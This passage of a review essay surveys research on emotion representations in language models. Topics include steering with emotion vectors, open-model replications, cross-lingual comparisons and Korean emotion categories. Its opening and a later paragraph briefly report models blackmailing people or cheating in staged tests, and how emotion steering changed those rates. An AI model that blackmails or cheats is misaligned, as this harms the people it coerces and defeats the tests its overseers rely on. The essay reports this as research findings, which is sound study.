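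Steering with several emotion vectors, notably "desperate" and "calm", changed how often the model blackmailed people or cheated in staged tests. Steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone can't explain these effects.

### What the researchers mean by functional emotions

The researchers use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled after humans under the influence of an emotion and driven by the model's representations of emotion concepts. The definition does not require feelings or a body. The researchers stress that functional emotions may work quite differently from human ones and that their results do not show that the model experiences anything.

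The researchers also looked for something closer to an emotion state, a representation of how a speaker feels that stays active whatever the speaker is talking about. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or discussed something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training dialogues. The model might still have a lasting state in a form that their methods can't detect, or it might retrieve a speaker's emotion from earlier text when needed.

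The vectors are not specific to Claude. The model has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly unrelated set for the other person's, and it uses the same directions whether the speakers are a user and the assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2". The researchers point out that humans usually experience emotions from a single point of view and that the emotions last for a while. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical assessment of such research, makes a similar distinction and argues that the strongest current evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

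In Anthropic's summary for general readers, Sofroniew and colleagues nevertheless defend using human emotion words for models. They argue that calling the model "desperate" refers to a specific, measurable pattern with demonstrable effects on behaviour, and that people who refuse to use such words may miss or misunderstand what the model does. This is a good argument for the vector but a less convincing one for its label, because the same pattern could go by several names.

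In one prompt, a user says they have stopped talking to most people and rely on the AI instead. On this prompt, the model had higher readings for "listless", "droopy" and "sullen" after its training as an assistant than before. The researchers interpreted these readings as concern for the user, which fits the model's reply much better than the sulking the labels suggest. But "concerned" isn't on the list, so no vector could have that name. They also interpreted an "afraid" vector as concern in another conversation, where a user seemed confused and possibly unwell.

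Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that models learn "culturally and linguistically grounded concepts of emotion" from their training text, and they think the resemblance to human ratings probably comes from that text too. If so, we should expect a model trained on a great deal of English to match English emotion words well, and the match is little evidence that the words fit anything beyond the habits of people who write in English.

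### Replications in open models

Outsiders can't repeat the measurements on Claude, because Anthropic does not publish its weights, but they can apply the method to models with public weights. The closest replication is Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). He used the base version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which had not been trained as an assistant. He kept the 171 words, the topics and the prompts, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories. He read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

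Dejan's *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), a self-published replication, studied a later Gemma model that Google had trained as an assistant, using stories written by a small Gemini model.

| | Sofroniew and colleagues | Hollowell | Dejan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model studied | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
| Writer of the stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
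| Number of stories | 205,200 | 205,200 | 171,000 |
| Variation on first component | 26% | 26.7% | 32–39% |
| Variation on second component | 15% | 13.4% | 12–16% |

(The ranges for Dejan cover 11 layers of the model.)

The first component corresponded to valence in all three models, so the main direction of variation is not unique to Claude or to Anthropic's training. In Hollowell's model, this component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72, a little below the 0.81 for Claude, but with only 45 words the difference could easily be due to chance.

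Arousal replicated less clearly. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 with the second component, almost exactly the original figure. But when he recalculated the components from only the 45 words that have human ratings, arousal no longer lined up with the second component, and in the model's earlier layers the correlation sometimes changed sign. He therefore did not count arousal as replicated. This is direct evidence that the arousal result, one of the headline results, depends on which words are on the list. Van der Ben and colleagues found that it also depends on which model writes the stories.

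Dejan reports that the second component in Gemma 4 is "disposition" rather than arousal, with words like "stubborn" and "spiteful" at one end and "serene" and "nostalgic" at the other. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Sofroniew and colleagues also found serene and reflective states at one end of their second component and angry ones at the other, but called it arousal. Researchers have to name each component themselves, using an English word that covers the words at both ends.

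The ten groups were also unstable, because the program that forms them starts from random points and gives somewhat different groups each time. Hollowell ran it 50 times and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which Jackson and colleagues had used to compare language families. Gemma's groupings scored 0.69 on average against each other and 0.66 against Claude's published grouping, so the two models agreed about as well as Gemma agreed with itself. The joy, anger and fear groups appeared reliably, whereas words such as "infatuated", "embarrassed" and "bored" moved between groups. "Disgusted", which the original grouping put with fear, was among the anger words in Dejan's model.

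Hollowell also asked why more than half of the words, 93 of the 171, fell on the unpleasant side of the first component. He compared each word's position with human valence ratings, which were available for 161 of the words, and found that the model did not place words further to the negative side than people did. The negative tilt therefore came from the word list, and the count does not show that models have more negative emotions than positive ones.

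In his measurements, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.987, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. So the 171 words do not represent 171 distinct emotions, and a language with one word for "afraid" and "scared" would lose almost nothing.

Neither replication provides strong support for the causal findings. Hollowell did not try to reproduce them. Dejan repeated the blackmail test, but the unsteered model already blackmailed in 86% of runs, and the steered rates ranged from 82% to 91%. The changes were small but in the expected direction, and the high starting rate left little room for an increase.

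### A test with fixed word vectors

Hollowell found that much of the structure existed before Gemma had done any processing. Every language model begins by looking up a fixed list of numbers for each token. When Hollowell built emotion vectors from these lists alone, the first component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, and "afraid" and "scared" were already very close together. Arousal was mostly absent, with a correlation of 0.18, so it had to come from the later layers.

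Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, took this idea further by removing the language model. He used three older sets of word vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, which give every word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. "Sharp" has the same numbers in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". To represent a story, he averaged the vectors of its words, which discards their order.

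Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used stories covering 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same instructions and a small open model. The instructions banned emotion words, and 493 of the model's 1,300 texts were discarded, nearly all because they named an emotion. Barenholtz built a direction for each emotion from 521 of the remaining stories and tested the directions on 188 others about new topics.

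He reports the results as AUC, the probability that a random story about the emotion scores higher than a random one about a different emotion. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The fixed word vectors scored between 0.84 and 0.88. When used to pick one of the 12 emotions for each story, they were right 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. He also tried using the fixed vector of the emotion word itself as the direction, with no stories, and still got an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

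The ban on emotion words is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. In one of the original "desperate" stories, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. The story doesn't contain "desperate", but it is full of words that often occur near that word. Barenholtz found the same in comments that people had written for other purposes. Removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

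His test shows that someone who reads an emotion from a model's activations may be reading word associations, but it doesn't rule out that the model has something more. He did not compare his word vectors with Claude on the same stories, and he describes their performance as a minimum that any model should be able to reach. In a parallel test on descriptions of pain, the word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88, while 25 language models scored 0.91 to 1.00.

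Barenholtz's test also leaves out two kinds of evidence. Averaged word vectors can't be used to examine prompts like the one about Tylenol, where only a number changes, because the words stay nearly the same. They also can't be used to test steering, because they have no behaviour to steer. Barenholtz thinks these two sources are the most likely to provide evidence about the model. The best-supported claim is therefore that certain directions in Claude's activations respond to the meaning of a situation and change what the model does. Successful classification isn't enough to show that the directions represent emotion concepts rather than the vocabulary that goes with them.

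An alternative explanation is that the emotion vectors consist largely of word associations. If so, they are likely to reflect English usage in particular, unless other languages have similar associations. The words that appear near "desperate" in English text, for example, reflect some of the situations that English speakers link to it. Experiments on multilingual models are directly relevant to this question.

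Researchers could also use steering to test the English grouping itself by comparing the English vectors with vectors based on another language's grouping. Some comparisons could reuse the existing stories. For example, to imitate a language with one word for anger and disgust, a researcher could pool the "angry" and "disgusted" stories, build a single vector and check whether it predicts and changes the model's behaviour as well as the two English ones. A word that cuts across English categories, such as *song*, would need new stories by someone who knows how people use it. Hollowell and Dejan both kept the original 171 words, so their results are comparable with Anthropic's but don't test the English grouping.

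## Emotion representations compared across languages inside one model

Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors for Claude from English stories, so their results give no evidence on whether a model represents emotions the same way in another language. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, compared English with Chinese inside two models with public weights, Google's Gemma 2 (nine billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (eight billion). English and Chinese emotion words activated many of the same internal features, and these shared features predicted how people rate words in both languages. This agreement may arise because English and Chinese speakers understand emotions in the same way, but there are other possible explanations.

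### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a model's activations is hard to interpret, because it usually responds to many unrelated things. Wu and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of items from a long dictionary. The items are directions, which researchers call features. The autoencoder approximates the activations *x* as

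*x* ≈ *z*₁*f*₁ + *z*₂*f*₂ + ... + *z*ₙ*f*ₙ

where each *f* is a feature and each *z* is its strength in this piece of text. Most of the strengths are zero, which is what "sparse" means.

Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (3, 3) can be written as 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) or as 3 × (1, 1). Training favours the second description because it uses one feature instead of two. If frightening texts often produce activations along (1, 1), that direction can become a feature for fear, even though neither number responds only to fear.

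The autoencoder learns its features without being given a list of concepts, so unlike the vectors for Claude, the features don't depend on a list of emotion words. Researchers find out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it, and they still have to decide which features count as emotional.

### Emotion features in English and Chinese

Wu and colleagues made that decision with 26 emotion categories from earlier work by the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner. They dropped another category, sexual desire, because it might lead a model to produce taboo content. Each category had one English label and one Chinese label.

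The researchers collected words associated with each label from Small World of Words, a project in which participants see a cue word and give three words that it brings to mind. This produced 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words. For each category, they kept up to ten words whose features most resembled those of the label, and recorded every feature that any of these words activated. The features for all 26 categories together form what they call the emotion space of that language. At most 260 words therefore define each space, and the researchers used the larger word sets to examine it.

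In Gemma's ninth layer, with a dictionary of 16,384 features, the English space had 8,249 features and the Chinese space 7,947. They shared 5,662. This overlap is less impressive given that two unrelated sets of these sizes, each about half of the dictionary, would share about 4,000 features by chance (8,249 × 7,947 / 16,384). It is also unlikely that half of the autoencoder's features have to do with emotion.

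The figures for single emotions are better evidence. On average, an emotion had 1,277 features in English and 1,353 in Chinese, with 485 shared between them, compared with about 105 expected by chance. Some of this overlap probably comes from features that respond to almost any word. Comparing English "joy" with Chinese "anger" would show how much of the overlap is specific to joy, but Wu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

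The overlap varied with depth. The researchers used two dictionaries for each layer, and the table gives averages per emotion for the smaller one.

| Model and layer | English features | Chinese features | Shared | Shared, as a percentage of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9 | 1,277 | 1,353 | 485 | 38% |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 1,269 | 1,135 | 695 | 55% |
| Gemma, layer 31 | 246 | 119 | 37 | 15% |
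| Llama, layer 7 | 2,518 | 2,976 | 1,111 | 44% |
| Llama, layer 15 | 1,185 | 1,843 | 457 | 39% |
| Llama, layer 23 | 428 | 572 | 113 | 26% |

In both models, the languages have least in common in the deepest of the three layers, where the model is closer to choosing words. The percentages also depend on the autoencoder. In Llama's seventh layer, quadrupling the dictionary size lowered the shared part from 44% to 34%. So no single percentage describes how much of "fear" is common to English and Chinese in these models.

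Some differences between the two spaces come from the labels. For "disgust" the researchers used *yànfán*, which is closer to being fed up, and for "awe" they used *jìngzhòng*, a word for deep respect. For "entrapment" they used *xiànjǐng*, an ordinary noun for a trap, which probably makes Chinese speakers think of hunters and fraud at least as often as of a feeling. Better translations might have produced more overlap in these categories, so a fixed list can hide similarities as well as differences.

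### Predicting ratings and steering answers

Wu and colleagues next tested whether the features match human judgements. They used existing ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words, and trained a program to predict a word's rating from the features that word activates. They gave the program all the features, only those in both emotion spaces, or only those in neither.

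In both models and both languages, the shared features predicted the ratings about as well as the complete dictionary, and significantly better than the features outside both spaces. Valence was easier to predict than arousal, which fits the weaker results for arousal in other studies. A program trained on one language could predict ratings in the other, but less accurately.

The way the shared features were chosen weakens their comparison with outside features. A feature counts as shared only if at least one of the chosen English words and at least one of the chosen Chinese words activate it. This favours features that respond to many words of any kind, which would help predict almost any property of a word. The researchers could have checked for this by building a second space from words for tools or furniture and testing whether it predicted valence equally well.

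The loss of accuracy between languages is the clearest sign in these tests of something specific to each language. However, different people rated the two sets of words on different scales, and rescaling the ratings to the same range could only partly correct for this. The test also included only words that occur in both sets of ratings, so words without a counterpart, such as the Japanese and German examples in the paper's introduction, could not affect the result.

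In a three-dimensional map of the emotion words, all three dimensions correlated significantly with both valence and arousal. But the emotion labels guided the program that made the map, which encouraged it to group "joy" words together and "anger" words together, and that alone would produce a gradient in valence. With 3,319 Chinese words, even a correlation of about 0.07 would be highly significant.

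For the steering tests, the researchers selected the most characteristic features of an emotion and added their directions to the model's activations. For English "fear" in Gemma, they used 45 of the 986 features. The models then wrote a sentence around each of 400 neutral English words, and a separate classifier judged the emotion of each sentence. As the researchers steered more strongly, the score for the intended emotion rose for all six emotions they tried, in both models.

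These 400 words and the classifier were English, so the measured results concern steering in English only. For Chinese there are three sample answers. After steering towards sadness, an athlete who has just won unexpectedly describes feeling hollow, and after steering towards excitement, a viewer of a horror film is thrilled. But after steering towards confusion, a scientist receiving the Nobel Prize describes overwhelming loneliness. It is also unclear whether the vectors were English or Chinese, because the caption to these examples attributes them to the English emotion space, while the description of the method says that each language had its own vectors. The examples are a small piece of evidence that emotion features work across languages, but only if the vectors were English.

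### Function vectors and eight datasets

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. A function vector represents a task rather than a concept. To build one, the researchers showed a model sentences with the correct emotion labels, recorded the outputs of a few components that pass on information about the task, then averaged these outputs and added them up. Adding the vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

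The vectors from different languages were very similar. Their cosine similarity was between 0.94 and 0.96 in Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, and between 0.85 and 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors also worked across languages. On German sentences, Qwen scored 16.9 out of 100 without a vector, 41.9 with the German vector and 44.1 with the English one.

However, the prompts that Xue and colleagues print have English instructions and English emotion labels, even when the sentence is German. In every language, then, the model's task was to answer with words such as "anger", "fear" or "joy". A vector for "answer with an English emotion label" would be similar whatever language the sentences were in. One of their examples fits this reading. When lists of colours and nations were added to the prompt as a distraction, the model labelled the sentence "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No.'" as "yellow".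 With the vector, it answered "fear", so the vector at least led it to choose from the emotion list.

The advantage of sharing also shrank when the prompt included worked examples. German sentences scored 64.6 with German examples and the German vector, but 44.3 with Chinese examples and the Chinese vector. Although the study is good evidence that a model can transfer a labelling task between languages, it is only weak evidence that the model understands *Angst* and "fear" in the same way.

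Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, worked with more natural and more varied text. They first found emotion directions in three families of models using synthetic sentences that express the same content with different emotions. They then compared these directions with those from eight human-written datasets in English and five other languages, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories, Italian YouTube comments, French texts for children, and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

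The emotion directions were similar to the synthetic ones, with an average cosine similarity between 0.83 and 0.94, and the results differed little between English and the other languages. In the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, the average was 0.93 for English and 0.94 for the rest. The distances between emotions matched less well. In one version of the OLMo model, about half of the layers distorted them severely, for English as much as for other languages.

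Reichman and colleagues also steered the models' classifications. In Llama, the share of texts the model assigned to the target emotion rose from 9% to 83% for English and from 8% to 84% for the other languages. Hindi gave the weakest results, especially for envy and excitement. They limit their claim of universality to languages and styles that are reasonably well represented in the training data. They interpret the first axis of the emotion directions as valence, as others have, but find something like arousal only on the fourth axis.

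Studies of individual neurons have found less agreement across languages. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites research on text models in which neurons that responded to an emotion in one language often did not respond to it in others. This is consistent with the findings of Reichman and colleagues, since a direction combines thousands of numbers and can be stable even if the neurons behind it vary. The degree of agreement therefore depends partly on whether researchers compare neurons or directions.

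### Three explanations of the agreement

People everywhere may share much of the structure, in which case Chinese and English texts would reflect the same similarities between emotions and a model could learn them from either language. This is plausible for valence, which also organised emotion words in all of Jackson and colleagues' language families. It is less plausible for the 26 categories, because those families differed so much in which emotions they grouped together. Models may also be more uniform than the people who wrote their training texts. According to *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), language models agree with one another about a typical emotion more closely than different groups of humans do, and they separate emotions more sharply. Agreement between languages within a model could therefore overstate agreement between their speakers.

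The category list may also have produced some of the agreement. The studies by Wu, Xue and Reichman and their colleagues all used categories fixed in advance, so they could not have discovered an emotion that Chinese or Hindi speakers distinguish but the list omits. The study of 2,474 languages had the same limitation. But a fixed list doesn't explain why the features overlap. If a model kept Chinese and English apart, the words for fear in the two languages would activate different features, however carefully the researchers had matched the labels.

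A third possibility is that the model processes Chinese through representations shaped by English. Chinese emotion words would then activate "English" features because the model learned most of what it knows about emotions from English text, and the overlap would reflect the training data rather than how Chinese speakers understand emotions. A good deal of evidence now bears on this question, though little of it concerns emotions.

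### Whether models work through English

The early evidence comes from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that the model's training data was 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. The data totaled two trillion tokens, so even the Chinese share came to about 2.6 billion.

A model normally turns its activations into a prediction of the next word only after the last layer. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which applies this step to earlier layers, to see which word the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In one test, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then the French word *fleur*. In the first half of the layers, no sensible word appeared. Then the English "flower" became the most probable, and the Chinese translation overtook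 it only near the end.

Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers of Llama 2 as working with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to those of other languages. They do not conclude that the model translates into English and thinks in it. The logit lens can't easily distinguish these possibilities because it always gives a word from the model's vocabulary, so an abstract concept of a flower would come out as "flower" if that were the nearest word.

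Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found stronger signs of English in longer texts. They had four models write sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, this happened with 71% of the words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya, a model trained on 23 languages. It happened much more with nouns and verbs than with grammatical words. When they steered the models towards topics such as animals, English vectors generally worked better than vectors in the language the model was writing, which is difficult to explain if the middle layers favour no language.

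This bears directly on Wu and colleagues' results, because Gemma 2 was the most English-centric of the four models Schut and colleagues tested, although they tested a larger version than Wu and colleagues used. The autoencoders may add further bias. Wu and colleagues used pretrained autoencoders and do not mention which languages these were trained on. An autoencoder trained mostly on English would have many features for distinctions that matter in English, and might represent Chinese words with those features.

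Newer studies have found further signs that models rely on English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that when models reason in languages with plenty of training data, their activations stay close to those for English, while languages with little data diverge more. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes separate spaces for individual languages and a shared, English-centred space where reasoning takes place. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) provides behavioural evidence. Models with access to a translation tool translated tasks into English and planned in English. Without the tool, they behaved less consistently across languages, and the effect was larger for models that had used it more. Models followed instructions to reason in the language of the task less than 1% of the time.

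The best evidence that models don't need English to form features shared across languages comes from training models on different mixtures of languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share from 90% to 20%. In every mixture, features in the middle layers responded to several languages, while features in the early and late layers were more language-specific. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same pattern.

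A shared space therefore doesn't require English. But Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that models trained mostly on English may still align with English in particular. Their measure shows whether languages share features, but not which language's distinctions those features follow. A model's inner vocabulary also needn't be purely English. When an audio model studied in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) processed English recordings and prompts, 52.6% of the words that researchers read from its middle layers were English and 38.5% were Chinese.

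Learning another language can also change how a model represents English concepts. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (*Double Trouble*, 2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. They measured where 1,000 English concepts lay between pairs of opposites, for example how close "wedding dress" was to red or white. In all 32 comparisons, learning a second language changed these positions more than retraining an English model from a different random start did. The changes were largest in the middle layers. The second language supplied half of the training steps in these models, so a language with 0.13% of the data probably affects English much less than English affects it.

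These findings are reasonably consistent. Models seem to form a shared space whatever languages they learn, and the languages in their training data influence where concepts lie in it. The training data of a model like Llama 2 is mostly English, so English probably contributed to the overlap in Gemma and Llama, but nobody has measured how much for emotions.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

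A researcher could adapt the method of Mukherjee and colleagues to emotions by training one model only on English and another only on Chinese, with the same design and amount of text. The Chinese text would have to come from native writers. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) notes that multilingual datasets often consist of translations from English, which would expose the Chinese model to English influence.

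The researcher would compare the two models twice, once using the same 26 categories for both and once using categories that speakers of each language create by sorting situations or emotion words without seeing a list. The researcher would also train a series of models on both languages, with the share of English rising from 10% to 90%. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | Separate models, same list | Separate models, each language's own categories | Chinese emotions as the share of English rises |
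|---|---|---|---|
| People share the structure | Agree | Agree | Stay the same |
| The list creates the agreement | Agree | Disagree | Stay the same |
| English shapes the space | Disagree | Disagree | Move towards English |

Separate models have no common coordinates, so the researcher would need some words to line them up. Words for numbers and family relations would suit this because Thompson and colleagues found that these words correspond best across languages. Training several models of the same language from different random starts would show how much two such models can be expected to disagree. The adjusted Rand index could then measure how similarly the models group emotions.

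*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) found that models trained separately on different languages had surprisingly similar representations. English therefore probably does not account for all of the agreement between languages, but the research did not examine emotions. A test on emotions would probably give mixed results, such as agreement on valence but disagreement on whether disgust belongs with anger or with fear. The necessary text exists, since Mukherjee and colleagues used collections of 100 million tokens in Chinese and seven other languages. A model trained on so little text may have a usable representation of fear and joy but not of nostalgia, so the finer categories, where languages are most likely to differ, would be the hardest to test.

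## Korean emotion words without English equivalents

Wu and colleagues fixed their 26 categories in advance, so they could not have found a Chinese emotion outside them. Korean is a good language for checking what such lists leave out, because researchers have built a category list from Korean words and have also searched Korean-English models for words with no equivalent in the other language.

### Two lists for online comments

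GoEmotions, which Google researchers published in 2020, has 27 emotion labels plus "neutral". People used them to label about 58,000 English comments from Reddit. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) reports that the Google researchers arrived at the 27 over several rounds of labelling, dropping emotions that were rare or hard to distinguish. The list therefore reflects what English speakers write about on Reddit as well as what English has words for.

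Many people have also used GoEmotions for Korean by machine-translating its comments. Jeon, Lee and Kim (2022) report in *User Guide for KOTE* that a Korean model trained this way reached hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. They wanted categories that suited Korean, so they collected 3,017 Korean emotion expressions, mostly from dictionaries. They used fixed word vectors, of the kind Barenholtz used, trained on Korean Wikipedia and other text. Vectors were available for 1,787 of the expressions, and a program sorted these into clusters.

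The number of emotion clusters the program found depended on its settings. Across more than 21,000 combinations of settings, the most likely number was 30. Jeon and colleagues thought this was too few for something as complicated as emotion, so they used the next most likely number, 136. They dropped clusters whose words seemed unrelated and split those that contained opposites, such as sadness and joy. This left 43 categories, which more than 3,000 native speakers applied to 50,000 Korean online comments. The resulting dataset, KOTE, depends much less on English than a translated GoEmotions does, but its categories still depend on the researchers' judgement.

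The table compares KOTE's 43 labels with the 27 in GoEmotions, using the English names and example words that Jeon and colleagues provide. Someone else might put a few labels in different rows.

| | KOTE labels |
|---|---|
| Same name in GoEmotions (14) | admiration, anger, disappointment, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, fear, gratitude, joy, pride, realization, relief, sadness, surprise |
| Near match in GoEmotions (13) | anxiety (nervousness), care (caring), despair (grief), dissatisfaction (disapproval), expectancy (optimism), guilt (remorse), happiness (joy), interest (curiosity), irritation (annoyance), shame (embarrassment), shock (surprise), sorrow (grief), welcome (approval) |
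| No counterpart (16) | arrogance, attracted, boredom, comfort, compassion, contempt, distrust, exhaustion, fed up, gessepany, laziness, pathetic, preposterous, reluctant, resolute, respect |

Of KOTE's labels, only "gessepany" remains in Korean, with "failure", "miserably" and "extorted" as its example words. GoEmotions omits boredom, contempt and respect, though English has words for all three, so a category's absence from an English list is poor evidence that English speakers lack the concept. Similarly, GoEmotions has "love" and KOTE doesn't, but only because the word fell into KOTE's "joy" cluster.

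Labels with the same name can also cover different things. KOTE's "relief" includes words for trust and intimacy, which few English speakers would call relief, and its "embarrassment" includes being disconcerted.

### A cat that refused a bath

One comment in KOTE teases a "silly cat" for making a fuss over a bath and ends with the equivalent of "LOL". Five people labelled it, and each could choose several labels. Four chose "preposterous", three chose "attracted", two chose "embarrassment" and two chose "interest". Six other labels, including "care" and "irritation", got one vote each.

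A GoEmotions rater would probably choose "amusement" because of the "LOL", and perhaps add "annoyance" or "love". None of these labels describes what four of the five Korean raters noticed. The example words for "preposterous" are "dumbfounded", "stunned", "stuffy", "enervated" and "WTF", so the category seems to mean being left speechless by something absurd. "Surprise" is the closest GoEmotions label, but the writer isn't really surprised that a cat dislikes water. "Attracted", which includes words for "cute" and "pretty", has no good equivalent either. English speakers can easily understand the comment's mix of disbelief and fondness, but a dataset labelled with GoEmotions would list it as ordinary amusement.

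"Preposterous" is also one of KOTE's most common categories, applied to 2,055 of the 5,000 test comments, or 41%. This figure is generous, because most comments needed only one rater's vote to receive the label. Jeon and colleagues trained a Korean language model to predict the labels and scored it with F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its predictions that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.78 for "preposterous", against an average of 0.56 over all labels. Frequent labels are easier to learn, and the model failed completely on "guilt", which had only 84 test cases. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to recognise a category that GoEmotions lacks.

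Jeon and colleagues also report that their model did better than the one trained on translated GoEmotions, which averaged 0.41, and they attribute this partly to their more suitable categories. They concede that the scores are hard to compare because the two models chose from different labels. Translation errors could also explain some of the difference.

Researchers still use GoEmotions as a benchmark for language models. Iyer and colleagues tested seven models with one to nine billion parameters on 36,308 of its comments. When a program sorted the models' activations without seeing any labels, the clearest division was into two groups, roughly pleasant and unpleasant. The researchers call this overcompression relative to the GoEmotions categories. A model that grouped comments by whether the writer was dumbfounded would agree less well with those labels.

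### EVOKE and its gaps

A lexical gap is a meaning for which one language has a single word and another does not. In *EVOKE*, Jung, Shin and Bergen (2026) looked for such gaps in 1,427 Korean and 1,399 English emotion words gathered from earlier lists. Two bilingual speakers consulted dictionaries and decided whether each word had a one-word equivalent in the other language.

According to bilingual speakers, all but 51 of the Korean words (3.6%) and 55 of the English words (3.9%) had at least one equivalent in the other language. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jackson and colleagues' finding that language families group emotion meanings very differently, because a word counted as having an equivalent even if that equivalent also had other meanings. On average, a Korean word had 1.61 English equivalents and an English word had 1.65 Korean ones. *Uulhata*, for instance, corresponds to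 "depressed", "dismal", "gloomy", "low", "down" and "blue", but doesn't match any of them exactly.

The best example of a real gap is the adjective *taptaphada*. It describes the dissatisfaction and discomfort people feel when someone's behaviour, or a situation, makes it hard for things to go as they expect. A person might feel it while explaining something for the fourth time to a relative who won't listen. "Frustrated" is close, but according to Jung, Shin and Bergen English has neither a word nor a standard phrase for the feeling. (Dictionaries often translate the word as "stuffy", so it may be behind the odd "stuffy" among KOTE's examples for "preposterous".)

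Some English emotion words also lack exact Korean equivalents, including "dismay" and "moody". Korean speakers can still describe a moody person with a phrase that means having strong changes of mood. Both words are gaps under the definition used in EVOKE, so a gap in this sense does not show that Korean speakers lack the concept.

### Finding gaps in a model's embeddings

Judging thousands of words by hand is slow, so Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) tried to find gaps automatically in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, using language models trained only on Korean and English. They put each emotion adjective into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean version, and recorded the model's activations for the word, a list of numbers called an embedding. Words with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings.

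If a Korean word has a good English equivalent, some English word should lie very close to it. A gap word should have only looser neighbours. Thompson and colleagues had compared neighbours in a similar way to see how well ordinary words align. A complication is that some words are close to almost everything, so being close to them means little. Jung and colleagues used a measure that corrects for this:

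CSLS(*x*, *y*) = 2 cos(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)

Here *x* is a Korean word, *y* is an English word, and cos is their cosine similarity. The correction *r*(*x*) is the average similarity between *x* and its ten closest English words, and *r*(*y*) is the average similarity between *y* and its ten closest Korean words. Each word's score is its CSLS with its nearest neighbour in the other language.

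Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Korean word for "sad" has a similarity of 0.80 with "sad", and that the averages *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*) are both 0.60. Its score is 1.60 − 1.20 = 0.40. Suppose also that the closest English word to *taptaphada* is "frustrated", at 0.70, but several other English words are nearly as close, so *r*(*x*) is 0.65 and *r*(*y*) is 0.60. The score is then 1.40 − 1.25 = 0.15. The similarities differ by only 0.10, but "sad" stands out from the other candidates and "frustrated" barely does.

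The researchers compared 19 Korean and 27 English gap words with 209 Korean and 235 English ordinary words, each of which had exactly one equivalent. They made the comparison in 4,000 embedding spaces for each language, using ten combinations of model and embedding type, four transformations of the embeddings and 100 random divisions of the ordinary words into training and test sets. Gap words had weaker neighbours than ordinary words in 94% of the Korean spaces and 97% of the English ones.

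These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. A space counted toward them if a random gap word was even slightly more likely than not to score below a random ordinary word. The 4,000 spaces also reuse the same few dozen gap words and ten sets of embeddings, so they are not 4,000 independent tests.

Jung and colleagues then trained a classifier to combine the scores and estimate how likely each word was to be a gap. Its AUC was 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English (guessing would give 0.5). With a cut-off of 50%, it flagged 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, along with many ordinary words. The researchers intend the result as a shortlist for bilingual experts, and it is good for that purpose. But the number of gap words the classifier flagged depended on one of its settings, and with some other values it flagged only 11 of the 19 Korean ones.

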